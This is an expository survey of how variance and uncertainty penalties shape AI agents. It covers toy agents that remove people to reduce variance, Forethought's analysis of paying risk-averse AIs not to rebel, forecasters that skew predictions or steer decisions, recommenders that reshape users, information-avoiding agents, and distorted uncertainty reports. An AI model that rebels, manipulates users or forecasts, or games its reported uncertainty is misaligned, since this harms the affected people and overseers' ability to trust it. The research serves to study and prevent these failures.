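One researcher tried to remove the agent's motive to reduce variance. The modified agent compares only its average output with the target, so it minimises |E[w] − N|, where w is its output and N is the target. An ordinary target-seeking agent minimises the expected distance, E|w − N|. With a target of 2,000 paperclips, the modified agent is indifferent between a guaranteed 2,000 and a coin toss between 1,000 and 3,000, because both average 2,000. The ordinary agent prefers the guaranteed 2,000 because the coin toss always misses by 1,000.

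The researcher tested both agents in a small simulation that lasted three steps and started with 100 paperclips, which was also the target. At each step the agent could make a paperclip, remove a person, add a person or do nothing. The people randomly made or destroyed paperclips. The ordinary agent removed everyone, whatever its training settings. Of the modified agents, 49% finished with fewer people on average than they started with, 38% with more, and 13% with the same number.

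The researcher's explanation is that the agents had to learn the averages from noisy data. Results varied more with more people, so the estimated average for adding a person was usually a little above or below 100, while the estimate for removing one was usually closer to 100. Sampling error therefore brought back some of the preference for removing people, even though the agents' rule ignored variance.

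The researcher dropped the idea after these mixed results and largely negative feedback. Critics pointed out that people affect the average as well as the variance, so the agent would still have a reason to remove anyone who moved the average away from the target. Even a truly indifferent agent would have no reason to leave people alone.

### Can payment outweigh the variance motive?

Forethought considers the variance motive as an objection to its plan to pay risk-averse AIs for cooperating. The plan treats cooperation as the safe choice, but an AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the world might see it as a gamble. Spending even a small payment slightly changes where people are and when they conceive children, so different people are born. Those people buy different products and found different companies, which could greatly change how many paperclips the world makes. An AI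 that controlled the world would be much less exposed to these effects, which gives it a reason to rebel.

In Forethought's calculation, the AI's utility is 1 − exp(−0.01p), where p is the number of paperclips. As before, the AI expects a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels. A successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips. Without long-run noise, the AI cooperates if the payment is worth more than 392.95 paperclips.

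Forethought then adds an independent random number of paperclips Y, always from the same distribution, to the other three outcomes: a failed rebellion, paid cooperation and unpaid cooperation. This multiplies the exponential term in each outcome's utility by

M = E[exp(−0.01Y)]

If Y averages zero, M is above 1, and it can be very large when Y varies widely. The expected loss from the noisy outcomes is 0.5 × M for rebellion and (0.49 + 0.51 × exp(−0.01x)) × M for cooperation. Once x is above 393.18, M's multiplier is smaller for cooperation, so extra noise adds more to the expected loss from rebellion than to the expected loss from cooperation. A payment worth 393.18 paperclips is therefore enough for any amount of noise, only 0.23 more than the AI needed without noise.

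The result depends on the shape of the utility function. With exponential utility, an extra paperclip always helps, and it helps most when there are few. Forethought's calculation doesn't cover an AI like Armstrong's, whose utility falls once output passes N. Extra widgets may only move that AI further from its target, and it would value a payment only if it could use the money to bring output closer to N, for example by buying guaranteed deliveries.

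The noise must also be the same after cooperation as after a failed rebellion. Suppose it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 paperclips after a failed rebellion. If the standard deviation is 1,001 after cooperation, M is about 10% larger after cooperation, and no payment is enough. If it is 999, a payment of about 210 paperclips is enough. The motive is therefore easy to outweigh when the noise is equal, but with noise this large, a 0.1% difference in standard deviation can determine whether any payment is enough.

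### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

An AI that only makes forecasts might seem safer, but a forecaster graded on accuracy also benefits when events are less variable. The usual way to grade a forecast is a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true probabilities gives the best expected grade. One example is the quadratic score:

score = 2 × probability given to what happened − sum of the squared probabilities

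If an event has a chance p and the forecaster says so, the expected score is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

If we count the event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its variance is p(1 − p). The expected grade for an honest forecast is therefore 1 minus twice the variance. The expected grade is 0.5 for a fair coin toss and 0.82 for an event with a 90% chance.

This doesn't matter if the forecaster can't affect the event. Most research on scoring rules assumes the forecaster can't, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. But a public forecast about a bank or a share price can change what people do.

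Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts of this kind in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the true probabilities after the forecaster announces it. For example, if an event has a 60% chance when the forecast is 60%, and any other forecast moves the true chance halfway from 60% towards that forecast, then 60% is the only fixed point.

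| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The 100% forecast scores best, although only the 60% forecast is honest. Forecasting 100% raises the event's true chance to 80%, which is 20 percentage points more than under the honest forecast but still 20 points less than the forecast claims. If the forecast had half as much influence on the event, the best-scoring forecast would be 65%, and the true chance would then be 61.25%.

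Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't score highest. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions, a highest-scoring forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never exactly honest.

The forecaster may also prefer some honest forecasts to others. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% both earn 0.82 and 60% earns 0.52, so the AI has a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to choose 10%, which keeps the bank safer, over 90%. With their formula for the readers' reaction, the highest-scoring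 forecast is that a run is certain, which earns 0.89 even though the chance of a run is then about 95%.

If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as one likes. But under such a rule, an expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the chance is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

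A more practical approach is to train the forecaster in steps, each of which treats the current probabilities of the outcomes as fixed and adjusts only the forecast to match them. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to an honest forecast without rewarding the forecaster for its effect on events. The honest forecast it reaches depends on where training started, so it might still settle on the 90% chance of a bank run.

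### Steering a decision towards the predictable option

Another way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible action and then choose between the actions, but this lets the forecaster influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

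If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, which is worse but easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie about the first action doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because nobody sees what that action would have done.

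Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Choosing a more predictable action raises every forecaster's score equally, so the gain cancels out and the reward depends only on relative accuracy. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. If one forecaster understates how good the best action is, another can get it chosen by forecasting honestly, and then gets a higher reward for being more accurate.

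Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecast. In small experiments, training on this relative score improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters won't know them.

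### Systems that shift their own users

A recommender system, which chooses what to show people online, can predict its users better by making them more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) attributes this idea to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that whether a system learns to do this depends on how engineers train it.

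In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero. The best prediction at any one step is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other's variance drops to zero at the next step. If both variances are 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step and removes 1 from it at the next.

Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used this trick. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce its immediate error, so it doesn't reward a prediction for making later errors smaller. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had suppressed the variance had smaller errors when the method compared them, so they spread. Large populations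 often failed the test, although the researchers had not changed the measure of accuracy.

The problem can also arise without selection between copies. In a second test, a program that was supposed to consider only its immediate reward could give up some of it to improve its next one. A standard learning method without population-based training still failed in three of five runs. This happened because the program's current action tended to match its previous one, so the current action seemed to earn the reward that the previous one had produced.

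Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that a different program received the benefits of each one's actions. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, with some exceptions for small populations.

They then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in that topic, and users who saw articles they liked became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed more and the mix of users changed faster. Usually, after a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were of one type. Moving the programs between environments did not work well here.

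The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are in reality, but it does show that the training method can increase them. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders trained to keep users engaged over a long period. Such a recommender gains by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulation, training for long-term engagement made users' preferences nearly the same. A recommender that optimized only for the next click also made them more alike, but to a lesser degree.

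Carroll and colleagues propose penalising this effect directly. They train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users, and compare this with how the same users would have changed if they had seen random recommendations. The penalty is larger when the chosen content would appeal less to those users as they would have been after random recommendations. On this measure, the recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than the one optimised only for the next click, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalty also discourages changes that are harmless but differ from those under random recommendations.

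*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that it is hard to tell whether a real recommender has manipulated its users. If the system keeps learning while people use it, its predictions could improve because it has learned more about its users or because it has changed them.

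## Changing uncertainty by choosing what to learn

An agent can also lower its penalty by changing what it knows instead of changing the world. Its choices about whether to inspect, test or ask questions affect how uncertain it will be when it acts. A penalty on spread can lead the agent to give up reward for useless information or, under a different way of scoring, to refuse useful information that it could get without giving up any reward.

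### What an agent can expect to learn

Suppose an agent is about to look for evidence on a claim X, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the possible results. Then

P(X) = sum over k of P(eₖ) × P(X given eₖ)

The right-hand side, the average of the agent's possible updated beliefs, equals its current belief. The agent therefore can't expect evidence to move its belief in a direction it chooses. Skyrms calls this the expectation principle in *The Value of Knowledge*, and AI safety researchers often call it conservation of expected evidence.

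The agent can still look where it will probably find support. But if its belief starts at 50% and a search has a 90% chance of raising it to 55%, the search must lower it to 5% the other 10% of the time.

The spread of beliefs is easier to influence. It follows from the law of total variance that learning never raises the variance on average, and the agent decides how much to learn. (A single result can still raise it. A warning light that moves the probability of a fault from 10% to 50% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25.)

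Stuart Armstrong made this point in a discussion of an agent that wants its expected utility to stay within a range. A commenter asked whether such an agent could seek out evidence for what it wants to believe. Armstrong replied that it can't bias its search, but "it can play on the variance". Suppose the agent wants its belief in X to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would settle the question. If its belief is already 0.5, it should avoid the tape. If its belief is 0.3, it could have an unreliable witness watch the tape and describe it vaguely. There might be a 20% chance that the description raises the belief to 0.5 and an 80% chance that it lowers it to 0.25, which still averages 0.3. Watching the tape directly would never put the belief in the range.

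The commenter also suggested that the agent could make itself trust a news source that always favours one side. Armstrong answered that the agent has to judge this plan by its current, unbiased beliefs, so it would foresee the mistake.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

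The proof compares two calculations. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k times the expected utility of action j given that result. Then

value of choosing now = max over j of [sum over k of g(k, j)]

value of looking first = sum over k of [max over j of g(k, j)]

An agent that looks at the result before acting can pick the best action for each possible result, and it can still take the action it would have chosen without looking. Looking first is therefore never worse than choosing now, and it is better if some result would lead the agent to a better action.

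For example, suppose an action pays 20 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent can take a safe 9 instead. A risk-neutral agent that can't learn the outcome in advance takes the gamble, which is worth 10 on average. If it can learn the outcome before choosing, it takes the gamble when that pays 20 and the safe 9 otherwise. This averages 14.5, so the information is worth 4.5. If the safe 9 isn't available, the agent gets 20 or 0 whether or not it learns the outcome first, so the information is worth nothing.

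Ramsey made the argument with a graph. If p is the probability of getting 20, the gamble's expected value is 20p, a straight line. When the agent can also choose the safe 9, the expected value of its best choice stays at 9 until p reaches 0.45 and then follows the line. This graph bends upwards, so an agent gains on average when evidence moves its belief from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Skyrms shows that the argument holds however the agent learns, provided it regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning.

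The theorem assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. For example, a prisoner who expects a captor to tamper with their reasoning lacks this certainty and has reason to avoid evidence.

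Some theories of choice reject the theorem even when these conditions hold. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates about the world, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. An agent that follows it would refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking is rational only when it makes the agent's action depend on the answer to a question.

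### Paying for knowledge that changes nothing

Suppose the agent must take an action that yields a reward of 20 or 0, and its penalty weight is λ = 0.5. The mean and standard deviation are both 10, so the score is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent inspects the action first, it will know the reward when it acts, so its score will be 20 or 0, which averages 10. An agent that scores actions only at the moment of acting will therefore give up as much as 5 units of reward for the inspection, half of what it expects to receive, even though the inspection doesn't change what it does.

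In general, for an unavoidable action,

highest price = λ × (current standard deviation − average standard deviation after looking)

An inspection that is right 80% of the time leaves a standard deviation of 8, so it is worth 1 to the agent. One that is 90% reliable is worth 2, and one that is 99% reliable is worth about 4. Going from 99% to certainty is worth roughly another 1, as much as the entire 80% inspection. A standard-deviation penalty therefore gives the agent a strong reason to keep checking things it already knows almost for certain.

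Ramsey's graph helps explain the mistake. The expected value of a single action is a straight line, so learning that doesn't change the agent's choice adds no expected value. The penalised score lies below that line except at the ends, where the agent is certain. Becoming certain therefore raises the average score even though the average payoff stays the same. For the same reason, an agent that scores actions with a variance or standard-deviation penalty when it acts never turns down free information.

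The entropic score can cause the same mistake. With β = 5, the uninspected action scores about 3.4, so an agent that takes a plain average of the later scores, 20 and 0, would accept a loss of up to 6.6 to inspect it. But if the agent combines the later scores with the entropic formula, as it does when planning backwards, it gets 3.4 again and would accept no loss to inspect.

### Refusing a free look

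The agent could instead score each whole plan before starting. Inspecting the unavoidable action leaves the plan's possible payoffs at 20 and 0, so the score stays at 5 and the agent won't give up any reward to inspect it.

Suppose the safe 9 is available again and λ = 2. The plan "look, then take the better option" yields 20 or 9, with a mean of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 5.5, so it scores 14.5 − 11 = 3.5. Taking the 9 without looking scores 9, so the agent refuses to look, even though looking would never leave it with less than 9 and would gain it 11 half the time. If somebody were about to reveal the answer anyway, the agent would sacrifice up to 5.5 to stop them. The agent refuses to look at any penalty weight λ above 1.

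| Plan | Average payoff | Average score at the moment of acting | Score of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable action, no look (λ = 0.5) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Unavoidable action after a look (λ = 0.5) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Safe 9, no look (λ = 2) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Look, then take the better option (λ = 2) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |

The overpayment happens because scoring at the moment of acting leaves out the spread between the possible results of a look, so the agent can escape the penalty by resolving its uncertainty just before it acts. The refusal happens because scoring whole plans counts that spread in full, even when one result is as good as not looking and the other is better.

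The agent's refusal to look also depends on what it expects to do later. After seeing the 20, it would face no uncertainty and would take the 20, just as the agent in the two-step game took the money after winning the toss. If it could commit to taking the 9 whatever it saw, it would have no reason to refuse to look, but it would gain nothing by looking.

### Information aversion in other theories

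Refusing free information is a common problem for theories that depart from expected utility. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any agent that violates the independence axiom will refuse free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers lottery M to lottery L, but prefers the combination with L when a die roll first decides whether it plays the lottery or receives a fixed prize. Somebody offers to reveal the roll before the agent commits to a lottery. If the agent accepts and the roll lets it play, it will pick M. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing the combination with M, which it likes less, so it declines.

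The entropic score satisfies independence because it ranks actions by expected utility, while penalties on the variance or standard deviation violate it. Wakker sets aside ordinary reasons for avoiding news, such as fear or the effort of remembering it, because he thinks they belong in the description of the outcomes. He concedes that a critic might then find the argument circular, since any refusal of information could be explained away as a change in the outcomes.

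The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that permits such refusals. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less, which gives the worst case more weight.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example with a hundred lottery tickets. Option S pays $1,000 whichever ticket the agent holds. Option T pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 for the rest. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, S scores 1,000 and T scores

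0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

so the agent picks S. But if it learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven, T scores (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and it switches. For the other tickets the options pay the same. Finding out whether the ticket is among the first eleven is therefore equivalent to taking T, and the agent prefers not to know. T's average payoff is $1,090, so avoiding the information lowers the agent's expected payoff by $90.

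This agent would still accept complete information. If it learned its exact ticket number, it would receive at least $1,000 every time and $2,000 a tenth of the time, which scores 1,010. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* proves that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. The agent that declined to choose between 20 and 9 refused perfect information, which it could do only because its penalty can favour dominated options. A score that respects dominance would prevent that refusal, but not every refusal of partial information.

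Agents that plan for the least favourable probabilities have the same difficulty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. One bet pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, and another pays 10 if it is red or yellow. The first bet's expected value could be as low as 3.33, if there are no yellow balls. The second's is 6.67 whatever the mix, so the agent prefers the second bet.

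Now suppose the agent can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black could be anywhere from one third to one, so the bet on black has a lowest value of 3.33 and the bet on red has a lowest value of 0. The agent would then switch to black. Because it foresees this switch, it values learning the answer at 3.33 and not learning it at 6.67.

### Is refusing ever reasonable?

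Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, defends refusing evidence in some cases, on the grounds that true evidence can be misleading. If an agent learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, it switches to T, and if it holds ticket 1, it then gets nothing instead of $1,000. The chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but it may not for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, applies the idea to faith, which she takes to involve ending the search for evidence before acting. Whether that is rational depends partly on how conclusive any contrary evidence would be.

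This defence doesn't apply to the agent that refuses to choose between 20 and 9. Looking could not mislead it into a worse choice, so there is no risk to weigh against the gain.

Buchak also suggested that avoiding evidence might serve an agent's practical goals but still be a mistake for an agent that wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that her theory doesn't allow this separation, because an agent that is cautious about losing money should be equally cautious about losing accuracy, and evidence can make a belief less accurate. They leave open whether we should accept that conclusion or give up this kind of risk avoidance.

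Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, offers a different defence. In the urn example, the agent will change its mind if it looks, so staying ignorant lets it carry out its original plan. The choice therefore depends on both the value of information and the value of commitment. If the agent could commit to any plan in advance, information would never have a negative value, because the agent could commit to ignoring it.

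Siniscalchi also changes the example so that the information is useful. If an uninformed agent can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red, its best worst-case value is 3.33. An informed agent could plan to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and on yellow if it is, which is worth 6.67. Without the power to commit, it would switch to black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, and its value would fall back to 3.33, the same as for the uninformed agent.

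Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the appeal to commitment. A player in a game may commit to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because argument won't remove the craving. But an agent constructs its own way of handling uncertainty, they argue, and should revise it if it makes the agent avoid data. Siniscalchi replies that an agent might keep its preferences after thinking them over, and that calling them irrational then only expresses the critic's taste.

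Letting an agent commit to a plan creates a further problem. Suppose the urn agent can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent chooses between betting on black and betting on red. With a fee of 3, its best plan is to pay and then bet on red. With a fee of 4, its best plan is to decline and then bet on black. An agent that always keeps to its plan therefore bets differently in two situations that differ only in money it has already spent or saved. Commitment removes the objection to looking, but the agent still wastes what it learns. In the example with the safe 9, keeping to the best-scoring plan would mean seeing the 20 and taking the 9.

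### Caution based on expected information gain

The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* proposes a different basis for caution. Many people expect an AI that is unsure of its utility function to act conservatively until it knows more. The post points out that if the AI doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs, it will simply maximise the average of the utility functions it considers plausible. What should make it careful is how much it expects to learn:

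expected information gain = E[D(belief after m more steps ‖ current belief)]

Here D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The robot facing unfamiliar lava should act differently depending on whether it can learn more. Crossing is worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal chance, and the detour loses 2. If the robot can't learn more, its expected information gain is zero, and it crosses if it maximises expected reward. If its designer will tell it what the lava is worth, the expected gain is log 3, or about 1.1 nats. The robot can then take the detour in the bad case and cross in the other two, which is worth 2.67 points on average, so it will wait for the answer if waiting loses less than that. This caution follows from Good's theorem and doesn't require a penalty for the spread of possible rewards.

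The agent stays cautious only as long as it expects to learn, and according to the post, the amount it expects to learn falls to zero fairly quickly. One commenter on the post says the AI would need a good grasp of its true utility function by then. Another replies that it needn't know the best policy exactly, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is good enough. The second commenter worries more that the AI's hypotheses may not include the true utility function, and that nothing guarantees the AI will interpret what people do correctly. In either case, the AI could stop learning and stop being careful while its beliefs were still wrong.

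Information gain also doesn't measure whether the information is useful. Inspecting the action that returns 20 or 0 yields log 2, or about 0.69 nats, whether or not the safe option of 9 is available. But inspecting raises a risk-neutral agent's expected return, by 4.5, only if the safe option is available. A designer who wants the agent to wait only when waiting helps should use the value of the information, which Good's calculation provides.

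A penalty on present uncertainty gives an agent a reason to learn. Penalizing expected information gain instead would give it a reason to avoid learning, which would be a new way to avoid caution. The robot, for example, could lower its expected gain to zero by never asking its designer about lava. Expected gain can also be zero when an agent isn't trying to avoid learning, as it is for an agent that observes only the first place in Young's hidden coin puzzle.

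## How training can distort reported uncertainty

An agent computes each action's penalised score from the spread that a network reports, which may differ from the true spread. Training can change the reported spread while the actions and the evidence about them stay the same. In the running example at λ = 0.5, B scores 10, A scores 9.5 and C scores 9. C moves into first place if the network reports C's spread as less than 10 instead of 12, which takes an error of about 17%. Even if the network reports C's spread accurately, C wins if the reported spreads are above 6 for B and above 2 for A. In both cases the agent makes the same choice as it would with no penalty, a gamble that yields 3 half the time.

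### Grading a reported spread

Networks that predict a mean and a variance usually learn both from the Gaussian log-loss. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, write it, apart from a constant, as

loss = ½ log(variance) + (outcome − mean)² / (2 × variance)

A larger reported variance raises the first term and lowers the second. The average loss is lowest when the mean is right and the reported variance equals the average squared error. B's outcomes are always 4 away from its mean, so a network that reports a standard deviation of 4 has an average loss of 1.89. The loss would be 2.69 if it reported 2 and 2.20 if it reported 8. The log-loss therefore rewards honest reports of the mean and variance, like a proper scoring rule for events.

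### When the policy's training reaches the report

Engineers often train a policy by computing the gradient of its score, which gives the rate at which the score would change with each adjustable number in the network, and then shifting the numbers in the direction that raises the score. The penalised score rises by λ for every unit the reported spread falls. If the gradient also adjusts the network that reports the spread, that network receives a second training signal, and training lowers the reported spread as well as improving the policy.

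The log-loss pulls the other way, so the report settles where the two forces balance. Suppose the network minimises the log-loss minus w times the penalised score, where w is the weight of the leaked signal. If σ is the true spread and s the reported one, the balance is at

s² + wλs³ = σ²

When w = 0, the agent reports its uncertainty honestly. The table shows the results at λ = 0.5 when the signal leaks equally into the reports for all three actions.

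| Action | Report at w = 0 | Report at w = 0.05 | Report at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.05 | Score at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.82 | 3.45 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| C | 12 | 10.66 | 8.76 | 9 | 9.7 | 10.6 |

C overtakes B when w is about 0.11. Large reported spreads shrink the most because the log-loss depends on the size of the error relative to the true spread, while each unit of reduction raises the score by the same amount. The leak therefore favours the actions that the penalty should discourage most. Raising λ also strengthens the pull towards reporting a smaller spread, so at w = 0.2, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 raises C's penalty only from 4.4 to 7.6.

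This calculation gives each action its own adjustable report. A real network shares parameters between actions, so the distortion could spread in less predictable ways. It can arise without intent if an engineer forgets to cut a connection.

### Variance as a way to ignore hard examples

Training with the log-loss alone can still go wrong. Each example pulls on the predicted mean with a force of

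(mean − outcome) / variance

An example with a high reported variance hardly affects what the network learns. If the reported variance matches the squared error, the size of the gradient on the network's prediction is one divided by the error. An example with an error of 0.1 then produces a gradient a hundred times larger than one with an error of 10, whereas ordinary squared-error training would reverse that ratio.

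When a network trained on the log-loss predicts some examples badly at first, it can assign them a high variance, which reduces their influence on training and keeps the predictions bad. Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and random noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates, a network trained on the log-loss still missed part of the wave, while one trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000. In a larger test on predicting physical motion, the log-loss network fitted the easy cases closely and assigned high uncertainty to a group of hard ones. The researchers found that these hard cases were the most important to predict, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

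The effect on a cautious agent can be large. Suppose C's outcome depends on a light instead of a coin toss, with 27 when the light is green and 3 when it is red. A network that never learned to use the light would report a mean of 15 and a spread of 12, so the agent would choose B every time. If the network had learned to use the light, the agent could collect 27 whenever it was green. Comparing the reported spread with the actual errors wouldn't expose the problem, because the first network's errors are as large as it reports. The report is wrong only about their cause, which is the network's poor fit rather than chance.

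As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by its reported variance raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 leaves the log-loss unchanged, while a power of 1 trains the mean as squared error would. A power of one half was generally the best compromise between accurate means and accurate variances. The gradient calculation must treat the multiplier as a constant. Otherwise, at a power of 1, the network would minimize its loss by reporting the same variance for every example, regardless of its errors.

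The discount on hard examples is useful when their outcomes really are noisy, because it makes the network fit the noise less closely. Seitzer and colleagues therefore let the engineer choose the power.

### Why honest ignorance is hard to reward

The log-loss scores a report of how widely outcomes scatter. An agent may also need to report its own ignorance, such as how unsure it is about a coin's chance of landing heads. Some networks output this uncertainty directly, as a distribution over possible probabilities. A narrower distribution means less reported uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads.

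Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses that researchers had proposed for training such networks. A common one averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. For a coin, let p be a possible chance of heads, and let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With squared error, the loss is then

average of (p − y)² = (average p − y)² + variance of p

The first term scores an ordinary forecast. The second is the epistemic uncertainty that the network reports, which can only add to the loss. Suppose a learner who started with no preference between the possible values of p has seen one head and one tail. Its belief now has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, so if it reports that belief honestly, its expected loss on the next toss is 0.30. If it instead reports certainty that p is 0.5, its expected loss is 0.25. Reporting no epistemic uncertainty minimizes the expected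 loss however many tosses the learner has seen.

Jensen's inequality extends this to every convex loss, because the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average input. With a concave loss, a learner that has seen more heads than tails does best by reporting that the coin always lands heads, even though the tails it has seen rule that out.

A common fix adds a penalty for certainty to the loss, equal to a weight times the divergence of the reported belief from a flat one. If the ordinary loss is the log-loss averaged over the data, the total is lowest when the network reports the belief a Bayesian would hold after 1/weight tosses. With a weight of 0.1, the network reports the uncertainty appropriate to ten tosses, whether it was trained on two or two thousand. The weight is right only if the engineer sets it to one divided by the actual number of tosses. Even then,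 the result depends on using the flat belief as a prior. Bengs and colleagues argue that some such dependence is unavoidable, because the data contain no true value of epistemic uncertainty to compare a report with.

A year later, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do better, and concluded that there seems to be none. A simple case explains why. One learner is certain that a coin is fair. Another is certain that both sides are the same, and thinks heads and tails equally likely. Both expect heads on the next toss with a probability of one half, so for any report, each has an expected loss of

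½ × loss(report, heads) + ½ × loss(report, tails)

The expected loss depends on a belief only through its average probability. Because the formula is the same for both learners, the same report is best for both, so no loss can make each of them do strictly better by reporting its own belief.

The 2023 paper also tries to prove the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, an honest report cannot even tie for the lowest expected loss. One of these conditions is that the loss is lower exactly when the report gives the observed outcome a higher average probability. The theorem is too broad, because a loss that applies the quadratic rule to the average of the reported belief meets this condition, and an honest report gets the lowest expected loss. But so does every other report with the same average, so this loss gives the network no reason to report its ignorance correctly.

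Ordinary forecasts don't have this problem because the outcomes follow the probabilities the forecaster is trying to state. Bengs and colleagues point out that grading beliefs about a probability in the same way would require a sample of true probabilities, and a coin has only one. Grading forecasts of several outcomes from the same source partly solves the problem. The learner who thinks the coin is fair gives two matching tosses a probability of one half, while the other learner is certain of a match, so a proper scoring rule for pairs of tosses can distinguish them. Most training data don't allow this, because each situation occurs only once.

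An ensemble also avoids this incentive. Each member makes an ordinary forecast under an ordinary loss, and no part of the loss depends on how much the members disagree. (They can still share errors that their disagreement doesn't show.)

### Models trained on their own certainty

Several groups have trained language models with certainty as the only reward. This is like dropping the mean from the penalised score and keeping only the penalty. They hope that a model is usually more certain when it is right, so it could improve without anyone supplying correct answers.

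*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called Intuitor. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, is the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own, averaged over the answer. It is zero if the model gives all tokens the same probability, and it rises without limit as the model gives unlikely tokens ever smaller probabilities.

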